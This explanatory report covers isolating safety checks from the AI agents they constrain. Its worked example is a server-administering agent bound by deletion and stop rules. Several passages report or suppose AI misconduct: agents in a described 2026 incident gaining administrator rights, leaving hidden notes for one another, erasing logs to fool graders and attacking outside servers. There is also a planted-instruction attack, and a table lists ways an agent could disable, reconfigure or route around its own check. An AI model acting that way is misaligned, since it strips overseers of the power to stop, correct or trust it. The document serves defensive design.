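# Isolating a Safety Check from the AI System It Constrains: Separate Deployment, Credentials, Capacity and Ownership

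## What is an invariant service, and what does isolating it mean?

An invariant service is a computer service that enforces a few invariants on another running system. Invariants are rules that must hold at every moment of operation. The name is a working label. Computer security researchers use the term "reference monitor", process engineers use "safety instrumented system", and AI agent developers use "out-of-process enforcement", all for a check that sits outside the system it constrains. For an AI system, the check must constrain the whole governed runtime, which consists of the model, its agent software, its tools and the processes it starts.

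Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers. The agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. It installs updates, moves work between machines and clears disks that are filling up. The company imposes two invariants. The agent may not delete data irreversibly without a signed human approval, and it must stop within 60 seconds of a stop order.

Both rules are easy to state and not very hard to program, but a check that enforces them can fail because of where it runs. An agent that administers servers has the authority to restart machines, change their configuration and use up their disk space as part of its job. If the check runs on one of those machines, the agent can accidentally switch it off during routine maintenance, even if the check's code is correct.

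### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose a disk is nearly full, and the model proposes deleting a storage volume that holds last year's order records. The agent software turns the proposal into a call to the storage system. The call first reaches the enforcement point, the place where a verdict takes effect. In this company, the enforcement point is a proxy, a program on the only network route between the agent and the storage system. The proxy holds the call and sends a description of it to the decision point, which applies the rule.

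The decision point must check whether the deletion would be irreversible and whether an authorised person has signed an approval for this volume. It cannot rely on the agent for either answer, so it consults a separate backup catalogue, a store of signed approvals, a list of the people entitled to sign, and a clock to see whether the approval has expired. Here the catalogue lists no second copy and the store holds no approval, so the decision point refuses the request. The proxy drops the call and returns an error, and a log records the request, the facts and the verdict.

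The control plane consists of the systems that deploy, configure, start and stop other systems. It put the proxy on its route and loaded the list of signatories before any of this happened, but was not otherwise involved. Anyone who can operate it can replace every other part of the check.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the same sequence as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. When an agent proposes a call *t* in state *s*, the monitor suspends the call and computes the resulting state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy blocks *s′*, the monitor discards it and the environment stays at *s*. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Judging the resulting state has an advantage over judging the command's wording, because an agent can destroy the order records by deleting the volume, reformatting the disk or overwriting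 the files, and all three lead to a state with no copy.

A safety check can defer its verdict. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine in which an agent runs. The monitor can release, refuse or defer an effect. A deferred file change goes into a staged copy that only the agent sees, and the agent keeps working while the change waits to be applied or discarded. The monitor only has to decide before the effect would become irreversible, which suits a rule about irreversible deletion.

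The backup catalogue is the weak point in the trace. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' calls, points out that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. Similarly, if the catalogue still lists a backup that somebody erased last month, a decision point that is working correctly will allow the last copy to be deleted.

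A stop order works differently because the agent makes no request that would trigger the check, so the service must be able to act without one. Once the operator has given the order, little remains to decide, and the main task is enforcement. Within 60 seconds, something must cut the agent off from its model's output, its credentials or its machines. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which enforces stop orders in the engine that generates the model's output.

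### The reference monitor and what it has to trust

The standard account of such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would be able to write and run their own programs, and a hostile user could try to take over the operating system, on which all protection depended. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do.

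Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection.
- It must always be invoked. If the operators suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

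The HIS 635, a machine of the time running the GCOS III operating system, failed all of them. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the register's checks suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into the system repeatedly.

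Current coding agents do little better. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of the three requirements. The prompt reaches the same model as the user's request, web pages and tool results, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they also found that access checks sat inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through in the shell. The server company would have the same gap if it put its deletion rule into a "delete volume" tool but left the agent a command line. Its stop rule could also fail unnoticed. In the experiments, a task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process, so a task could be reported as stopped while the process kept running.

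Claims to be tamper-proof need a close reading because they can rest on very different barriers. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for ARM, a proxy between an agent and its tools, and bases the tamper-proof claim largely on running the proxy in a separate process from the model. *Agenra* also forbids the agent to change policy or issue approvals, but it enforces this through the identity of objects inside a single Python process. *Agenra* acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If an agent could run its own code in that process, no barrier would separate it from the check.

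The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an invariant to hold. "Trusted" means that the invariant depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. In KAIROS, they are the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, but not the agent or its model. Hempel and colleagues claim that if these parts work correctly and no unmonitored channel leads out of the virtual machine, no effect leaves before the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully adversarial. They call this confinement. They make no such guarantee for authorisation, the choice of which effects to release. A fixed policy decides most cases and defers the rest to a language model or a human reviewer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through text planted in what an agent reads, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The remaining attacks succeed because of wrong authorisation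 decisions, which stronger isolation of the monitor would not have prevented.

For the server company, the trusted computing base of the deletion rule includes the proxy, the decision code, the backup catalogue, the approvers' signing keys, the host on which all this runs, the control plane that can replace it, and the people who can log in to that control plane. Isolating the check means going through this list and removing whatever the governed runtime can also alter, exhaust or administer. Anything the check still shares with the system it constrains can cause a co-located failure, meaning the loss of the check through that shared part.

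Anderson's requirements do not cover part of this list. They presuppose properly working or fault-tolerant hardware, reliable identification of users and protected communications. KAIROS also sets availability aside. This omission may be acceptable for a rule against deletion, since no deletions get through if the proxy on the only route crashes. But the crash of a stop service does not by itself stop anything. An invariant service must therefore be running and have spare capacity when somebody needs it, which the classical definition does not require.

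### Sharing less, and splitting the keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which bear directly on isolation. One is least common mechanism, the advice to minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because any shared mechanism may carry information from one user to another and has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one. The paper's most relevant point here is that users with their own copy of a function can avoid harm from a mistake in the shared one. For example, if the company's agent and its check use the same message queue, a fault in the queue stops messages for both.

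Separation of privilege is the observation that a lock requiring two keys is more secure than a lock requiring one. Different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so does the deletion rule, which requires both a request from the agent and a signature from a person. The protection depends on keeping the two keys apart. If the signing key is in a file on a server that the agent administers, the agent holds both keys and can approve its own deletion requests.

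Applying either principle adds complexity, which conflicts with another of the eight, economy of mechanism, the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible. A separate check needs its own network link, deployment process and keys, all of which somebody must inspect and maintain. Saltzer and Schroeder present the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A shared component is therefore a reason to review the design, but leaving it shared is sometimes the right decision.

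### Willingness to stop and the power to stop

Another approach to the same danger is to design the agent itself to accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals give it an incentive to resist. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new agents or modifies itself.

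The property has proved hard to specify. In the simplest model that Soares and colleagues study, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its ordinary goals if nobody presses the button, and from a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make sacrifices to prevent the press if this reward is too low, for instance by deceiving the programmers, and to bring the press about if it is too high. A reward exactly equal to the value of the best outcome available without a press removes both incentives in this small model, but they could not show that any of their proposals met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley restates their aim as the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses the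 button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

An invariant service provides a way to make correction effective whether or not the agent is corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction. The server agent might be willing to stop but keep running because its software has hung or because a process it started an hour ago never receives the order. A service that cuts the agent's access after 40 seconds has met its invariant even if the agent was working against the service the whole time.

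Soares and colleagues are wary of relying on the second kind of protection. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a smarter-than-human agent may find ways around limits that look solid to the people who set them. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. Their objection is a good reason not to treat an outside check as a substitute for a well-disposed agent, but a much weaker reason not to have a check at all. A check can still help when software hangs or an agent misreads its instructions, since neither involves a wish to resist. Operators who cannot verify an agent's disposition also need some protection in case they have misjudged it.

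The two approaches conflict on one point. An agent that can repair its own shutdown button has write access to the button, which isolation is meant to deny. The milder half of the clause resolves this conflict, since an agent under an isolated check should report the fault and leave the repair to people.

### Four things to separate, four ways to lose the check

The company can deploy its check separately from its agent, on different machines under different control planes. It can separate credentials so that no account available to the agent can alter the check or sign an approval. It can separate capacity by reserving processor time, memory and network connections for the check that the agent's work cannot consume. It can also separate ownership by putting the check under people who are not responsible for the agent's output.

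An accident can threaten the check. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change deployed to a control plane cluster that mainly handled low-priority work but also managed some production models. After the change, ChatGPT search returned many more errors than usual for about 35 minutes. The write-up does not concern a safety check, but a stop service managed by that cluster would have been exposed to the same change. Even without a faulty change, an agent that starts ten thousand jobs can overload the machines it shares with a check, leaving the check without the processor time to answer.

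The governed runtime can also be hostile or misdirected, either because an attacker has planted instructions or because of how it pursues its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which models under evaluation exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. The remaining source of trouble is pressure inside the organisation. A team that is late with a migration may want the approval rule lifted for the weekend, and if it owns both the check and the agent, it can lift the rule without asking anyone.

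These problems do not correspond one-to-one with the separations. Separate credentials do not keep a check from being starved of processor time, and reserved machines do not stop the manager who pays for both systems from ordering the rule switched off. A hostile runtime may try the machines, the accounts and the capacity in turn, and it can interfere with the check if any one of them is shared.

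## Why can a correct check be defeated by the system it shares a host with?

A proof that a check is correct shows only that the check enforces its rule if its surroundings meet certain conditions. Those surroundings include the memory it runs in, its configuration, its clock, the facts it receives, the processor time it gets and the network routes around it. An agent that administers the same machine may be able to change some of these or use them up, so the check can fail to enforce its rule even though the proof is still valid.

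Suppose the server company's deletion approvals expire after 24 hours. The check subtracts the time of signature from the time on the host's clock and accepts the approval if the difference is under 24 hours. A programmer can prove that this code never accepts a larger difference. Then the agent sets the host's clock back ten hours to test a scheduled job. An approval signed 30 hours ago now appears to be 20 hours old, so the check accepts it. The company loses data on an expired approval, even though the code worked as the programmer proved it would.

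### The argument, premise by premise

Let *I* be the invariant and *A* the full set of assumptions about the check's surroundings. The argument has four premises.

1. A proof of the check establishes that *A* implies *I*. It does not establish *I* alone.
2. Some assumptions in *A* concern things that the check's own code does not control, such as the clock or the scheduler, the part of the operating system that shares out processor time.
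3. The governed runtime has the authority to make at least one of these assumptions false. Authority here means everything the runtime can bring about, including by exhausting a resource, and not only what its list of permissions allows.
4. At some point the runtime uses that authority, by accident or on purpose.

So *A* will at some point be false. The implication from *A* to *I* will still be true, because it only covers cases where *A* is true, but nobody can then use it to conclude that *I* holds.

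More verification can remove some of the assumptions in *A*, but not all of them. A team that also verifies the operating system can prove that memory protection works instead of assuming it. The larger proof still depends on assumptions about the processor, how the machine starts up and the configuration operators load.

The second premise is easy to overlook for rules with a deadline. Suppose the check needs 0.2 seconds of processor time to carry out a stop order. On a 32-core host where it shares the processors equally with ten thousand busy jobs, it takes more than 62 seconds to get that time, so it misses its 60-second limit even though its code is correct.

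The invariant breaks only when an assumption is false at the same time as a forbidden action is attempted. If the clock is wrong for an afternoon in which nobody asks for a deletion, the company loses nothing. A badly placed check can therefore run for years without visible harm, so its clean record is weak evidence that its assumptions are safe.

The table lists five things that a check and an agent often share on one host. The failures are illustrations from the server company.

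| Shared element | What the check assumes | Accidental failure | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervisor (starts programs and restarts them after a crash) | The check is running | An update restarts every service, and the supervisor gives up on the check after several failed starts | The agent tells the supervisor to stop the check and not restart it |
| Configuration file | The rules in the file are the ones the company set | A clean-up job restores an old copy that lacks the deletion rule | The agent adds a storage volume to the list of exemptions |
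| Log | Every verdict and stop order leaves a record | The agent's own output fills the disk, and the check can no longer write | The agent erases the entry that records a refusal |
| Clock | The time on the host is the real time | The agent repairs the time service, the clock jumps back ten minutes, and a 60-second countdown takes eleven | The agent sets the clock to a date on which an expired approval was valid |
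| Network route | Every deletion passes through the proxy | A routing change opens a second path to the storage system | The agent sends the deletion through another service that may reach the storage system |

Models have already tried to interfere with checks deliberately. In its technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes models that cheated on a task and then tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set one, so the agent gave itself administrator rights in its environment and changed the time. It did this to complete its assignment, and the argument here does not depend on any worse motive. None of the attempts to tamper with logs that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors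 finally read, as one would expect if the agents had no access to those logs.

### Checks that share a machine safely

The third premise does not follow from sharing a machine. One counterexample is the inlined reference monitor, which Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider described in 2000. This check runs inside the same program as the code it constrains. Before the program runs, a tool called a rewriter inserts a test in front of every operation that the policy covers. For example, before an instruction that opens a file, it inserts a few instructions that look up whether the program may open that file. The host then runs only the rewritten version.

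Inserting a test into a program is safe if the program can neither jump past the test nor overwrite the data the test relies on. A type-safe language such as Java can guarantee both, because its programs cannot jump to arbitrary addresses or write to arbitrary places in memory. The program and the test share memory and a scheduler, but the program has no operation that can interfere with the test.

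An AI agent with a command line undermines this arrangement because it can write and start programs that the rewriter has never processed. The company could restore the guarantee by requiring every program on the machine to pass through the rewriter before it runs, but that is hard to enforce on a general-purpose server. *Agenra*'s protection inside a single Python process has the same limit.

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only over channels that the designers have listed. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. Each partition has its own memory, and some kernels also give each one fixed slots of processor time. If the agent runs in one partition and the check in another, the agent can crash, fill its own memory or execute hostile code without altering the check's memory. If the kernel's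 developers have proved that it keeps partitions apart, this protection does not depend on what the agent's code does.

The kernel's proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works and that the partition plan is the one the designers intended. An agent that could edit the plan, or restart the machine with a different kernel, would make the third premise true again. The server company's agent might be able to do both, because its job is administering machines. The same kernel on the same computer could therefore protect a check from an agent that drafts reports but not from one that maintains servers.

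Distance alone does not protect a check. If the company moves the check to a data centre on another continent but leaves it in the cloud account that the agent administers, the agent can delete it as easily as before. Distance helps only if it removes the runtime's authority to change what the check relies on.

Running the check on a second machine is often a good way to protect it. Few operators can list everything that an agent with a command line can do to its own host. A second machine puts the process supervisor, the local disk and the scheduler out of the agent's reach, along with whatever nobody thought to list. It also helps when the agent's host crashes, which can happen even if the agent has no authority over the host. How much separation a check needs depends on what the agent can do and what the operator can afford.

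### The Therac-25 and the Toyota throttle

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. In six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. The older Therac-20 added a computer to a design that could already work without one. It kept independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. When the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the Therac-25, it decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and gave more of its work to software.

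The software that delivered the treatment and the software that checked its safety ran on one minicomputer under one scheduler. The task that controlled the electron gun and the dose rate also monitored two of the interlocks. Tasks exchanged information through shared memory without reliable synchronisation, so one task could act on a value that another was about to change.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator entered a treatment mode, moved to the command line, went back to correct the mode and returned, all within the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. One software task positioned the turntable, which holds the equipment that shapes the beam, according to the corrected entry. Another had already loaded the beam settings for the old entry and did not register the correction. The beam settings therefore did not match the turntable's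 position, and the software apparently had no test for the mismatch.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. Ever since a University of Chicago teaching centre acquired one, the machine's fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class started using it, sometimes three times a week. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, heard the news from Tyler and traced the blown fuses to certain editing sequences and then to the bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger.

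But the interlocks had also hidden the defect, because nobody had recognized the blown fuses as a sign of faulty software. AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without the quality assurance manager's knowledge. A separate check that blocks errors without reporting them can let operators go on trusting the faulty system, and perhaps reuse its code somewhere that lacks the check. The check should report each time it acts, and someone should investigate the cause.

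The argument about proofs concerns correct programs that fail when their surroundings do, so the Therac-25 is only limited evidence for it. Some of the machine's software checks were faulty and others were missing. The closest parallel is AECL's safety analysis of March 1983, which excluded by assumption any programming errors left after testing. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a single software error, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system that the software is part of.

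AECL's first correction plan, in June 1986, put a check out of the software's reach. A new circuit would shut the beam down after a single abnormally high pulse, and only administrative staff could reset it. But hardware alone doesn't guarantee this independence. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades later, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A fault in that software can then disable the backup too.

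In litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars with electronic throttles, the plaintiffs' software expert said that one software task ran both throttle control and fail-safes. The facts remain contested, but if the expert was right, a fault that stopped the task would have disabled both throttle control and the protection against that fault.

The main public study of unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles is NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The safety regulator brought in NASA's engineers after Congress asked for an inquiry. According to the US Department of Transportation, Michael Kirsch, a principal engineer at NASA, said NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The regulator knew of two causes, both mechanical: accelerator pedals that stuck and pedals trapped by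 floor mats.

IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reports that Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further than Kirsch and said there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Kirsch's statement is weaker, since failing to find evidence of a malfunction does not prove that none could occur. It is also compatible with the expert's description of the task, because NASA's finding was about what caused the reported accelerations, while the expert's claim was about what would happen to the fail-safes if one task died. A shared task can be a poor design without having caused any particular crash, so the Toyota case adds little to the evidence that co-located checks cause accidents.

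### Do the stop functions of agent frameworks stop agents?

Developers usually connect a model to its tools through an agent framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps. Most frameworks offer ways to stop an agent, such as an approval gate that pauses before a sensitive action, a command that cancels a run, or a time limit. These controls run inside the framework, under the same scheduling as the actions they are supposed to stop. Khan (2026) tested whether such controls work in six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

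The tests used no language model. Khan wrote a very small workflow for each function and fixed in advance what would count as a violation. Each simulated action added an entry to a log at the moment a real one would have taken effect, such as when a mail server accepts an email. In the main test, one workflow step had an approval gate on one branch and an action on a parallel branch. The framework failed if the action ran while the workflow was waiting for a person to decide.

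All five frameworks with such a gate failed, each because the gate suspended its own branch while the parallel branch carried on. The action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a rejection, so no reviewer could have stopped it in time. In a demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. CrewAI had no gate to test because it collects human feedback only after a tool has run.

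Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one gate. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path.

The gate did hold back the actions placed behind it, and a developer who puts a payment on a parallel branch has arguably not put it behind the gate. Khan replies that operators have good reason to expect the gate to hold that payment too. LangGraph's documentation describes the function as pausing the whole workflow, and somebody who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait. Khan therefore calls the result a mismatch between what the functions imply and what they do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

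In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate worker thread could finish its action after the caller had received confirmation that the run was cancelled. In LangGraph.js, this happened even without a worker thread. Time limits behaved differently across frameworks. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect, whereas the OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on any tool it could not interrupt. Rejecting the limit is the better design because the developer finds out during construction that it would not work.

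Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by running four of them 300 times each on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tended to produce parallel calls. The action executed despite the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action escaped the pause (of 300) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 0 |

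The action escaped the check every time a model issued the sensitive call in parallel with others, so the differences between models come from how often they issue it that way. A newer model would change that frequency but not the framework's behaviour.

The rate in ordinary use is unknown and may be low. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, two models issued 71 batches containing a sensitive call, and none paired it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two sensitive changes in the same batch in 9 of its 52 cases. On five operations that need two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public reports of failed stop functions, but no user in them described an action that ran while somebody was deciding on it.

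Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that must release every action before it can take effect. It holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, and permanently blocks rejected actions. It also blocks repeats of actions it has already released and everything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, the same 1,200 runs produced no escapes. The framework's branches still race one another, but no action can take effect without a release, whichever branch wins.

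SoundGate's proof also gives only conditional protection. Khan verified a model of the gate's decision logic and tested the running code against that model. The work uncovered two bugs, one of which let different runs interfere with each other when they used the same label for an action. The verified properties concern the gate's verdicts, so they protect the outside world only if the gate checks every action first.

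Either developers or the operating system can be responsible for making sure every action goes through the gate. If developers have to wrap each tool in a call to the gate, one forgotten wrapper lets actions through without warning. Khan therefore also ran the tools under operating-system rules that let them connect only to the gate over the network. Under those rules, a tool with no wrapper produces an error the first time it tries to act. Files and shared memory needed similar rules.

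In one of these set-ups, the gate and the tools ran on the same machine, inside the same restricted network compartment, and the separation still held. Khan acknowledges that a framework could also build in a sound gate if the workflow's scheduling cannot override it. Both points fit the conclusion that whether the system can interfere with the check matters more than how separately the two are deployed. But the guarantee ends if a tool gains higher privileges or exploits a flaw in the operating system, so it would not cover an agent that administers the host. The results also come from a single independent researcher who tested his own remedy.

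### Shared infrastructure in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident shows the same dependence across many machines. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. It let agents in the sandboxes install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself and that could download from the internet. According to OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory.

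From May onwards, agents that should have worked separately left notes for one another in the package service. In late June some of them gained administrator control of it, and on 4 July the volume of their activity made it unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and within days agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 servers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites findings by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about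 700 took part in the attack.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that the package service had become a route for bringing in software, a target for agents seeking more privileges, and a memory that outlasted individual runs. Raftari argues that this combination amplified the risk. The rule "no internet access" depended on the package service doing nothing but fetch packages. Although the service was separate from the sandboxes, the agents could write to it, overload it and eventually administer it, so they had enough control to make it do other things.

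Similarly, OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective because it expects that models may attack the controls themselves. For high-risk workloads, it is adding separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, along with controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

The incident is better evidence about containment than about the loss of a running safety monitor. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it acknowledges that they were not running on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it tested this retrospectively, after improving their ability to catch this kind of behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on an alert. When a different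 security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Most of the account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, examined the incident at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The notes in May, the outage on 4 July and the agents' later move into an OpenAI research cluster all fall outside that period.

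Even after detecting the agents, OpenAI needed days to stop them all. It noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping evaluation runs that day and blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the internal model family was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down. It is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

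## How far apart should the check and the system run?

A check should run far enough from an agent that full control of the agent's machine does not give control of the check. If an agent drafts reports inside a virtual machine, its check may be able to run on the computer that hosts the virtual machine. The server company's agent administers host computers, so the company should run its check in a cluster or cloud account where the agent has no rights.

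### From a shared process to separate hardware

The table lists six arrangements in order of distance. Full control here means administrator rights over the operating system or container in which the agent's code runs. An agent may hold those rights from the start or gain them through a software flaw.

| Where the check runs | What survives if the agent has full control | What the step costs |
|---|---|---|
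| In the agent's process, as a library | Nothing, because the agent's code can overwrite the check in memory | Almost no delay and a few extra lines of code |
| In a separate process on the same operating system | Nothing, because an administrator can stop the process or replace its program | A message between programs for each action, and a second program to keep running |
| Outside a container that holds the agent | The check, as long as the agent does not break into the kernel that both share | Start-up time, and container images to build and patch |
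| On the host, outside a virtual machine that holds the agent | The check and anything it is holding back, unless the agent escapes from the virtual machine | Memory for a second kernel, boot time, and one more thing that can fail at start-up |
| In a separate cluster or cloud account | The check, even if the agent takes over the whole host, provided no login or control plane reaches both sides | A network round trip for each decision, a second deployment process, and staff to run it |
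| On separate hardware with its own power and its own means of stopping the agent | The check, even if the agent's cluster and control plane are both lost | Equipment, spares, site visits and slow changes |

The first two arrangements protect the check equally poorly from an administrator, but a separate process is still worth having when the agent lacks administrator rights. The operating system then keeps the agent out of the check's memory, and the check keeps running if the agent's program crashes.

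A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, but they still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent that exploits one flaw in that kernel can escape the container and take control of the check as well. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company runs the code that its model Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers on isolated servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel gains no control of the host unless it also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

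A separate cloud account guards against the loss of the host. But the administrators of a company's whole cloud organisation often have a login that reaches every account, so two accounts can be less separate than they look.

Separate hardware is most useful where cutting the power is a safe way to stop. A relay can disconnect one robot or one rack of servers even if all the software on it is hostile. Separate hardware helps less when an agent's work is spread across a data centre, because a power switch only stops the machines that people have identified, and they can miss some. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff overlooked one running version of their model.

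The decision point and the enforcement point can run at different distances from the AI system, and for most rules the enforcement point's position matters more. A company could put its decision code on a locked server in another country but leave enforcement to a library in the agent's process. An agent that overwrote the library could then act without a decision from the server, so the server's distance would give no protection.

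Published agent software mostly uses the least separated options in the table. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available projects, 67 of them open source, from a list frozen on 23 March 2026. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its memory. Tools ran on the host with no isolation in 17% of the projects, in separate processes in 45%, and in containers in 31%. The other 7% used WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that can call only the functions their host provides.

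These shares show where tools run but not where checks run, since a project can put its tools in a container while its approval code stays in the agent's process. Wei also reports that every project with containers had a policy engine, a component that applies written rules to actions, compared with 23% of the others. That would suggest that projects tend to adopt isolation and rules together, but the supporting statistics contain an error. Wei gives 0.89 as the fraction of projects that combine container isolation with such rules, which is impossible if only 31% use containers.

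### Enforcement where every effect must pass

A check inside one tool misses whatever the agent does through the shell, as Li and colleagues found in coding agents. Developers can add checks to more tools, but they cannot list in advance every script an agent might write. They have much less to list at the edge of the agent's environment, because the agent can affect anything outside it only through file operations and network requests.

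KAIROS, the monitor by Hempel and colleagues, is built on this observation. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and three channels lead out of it. A program on the host handles every operation on the user's working directory. A firewall rule sends all outgoing network traffic through a proxy on the host, which decrypts and inspects it. The third channel is a terminal that carries the task in and the answer out. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as the same kind of event, and the agent's software needs no changes.

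An example from the KAIROS paper shows why the monitor sometimes holds an effect. An agent setting up a code repository reads a guide planted by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody commits code. Many legitimate projects install hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. KAIROS instead writes the hook to a staged copy of the directory, leaving the user's real directory unchanged, and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy refuses that request, and the reviewer, a language model by default, now has the evidence to discard the hook.

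The boundary itself adds little delay. It added about 1.9 milliseconds per operation over 200 cycles of creating, writing, saving, reading and deleting small files, and an average of 1.15 milliseconds per request over 50 permitted network requests. The reviewing model adds more overhead, raising token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

Holding effects also keeps the agent useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, where attack success fell to 2.7%, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when not under attack, close to the 82.7% it completed without any defence. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse everything the fixed policy could not clear, task completion dropped to 42.7% and attack success hardly changed. A company that installed this stricter version would probably soon face demands to switch it off.

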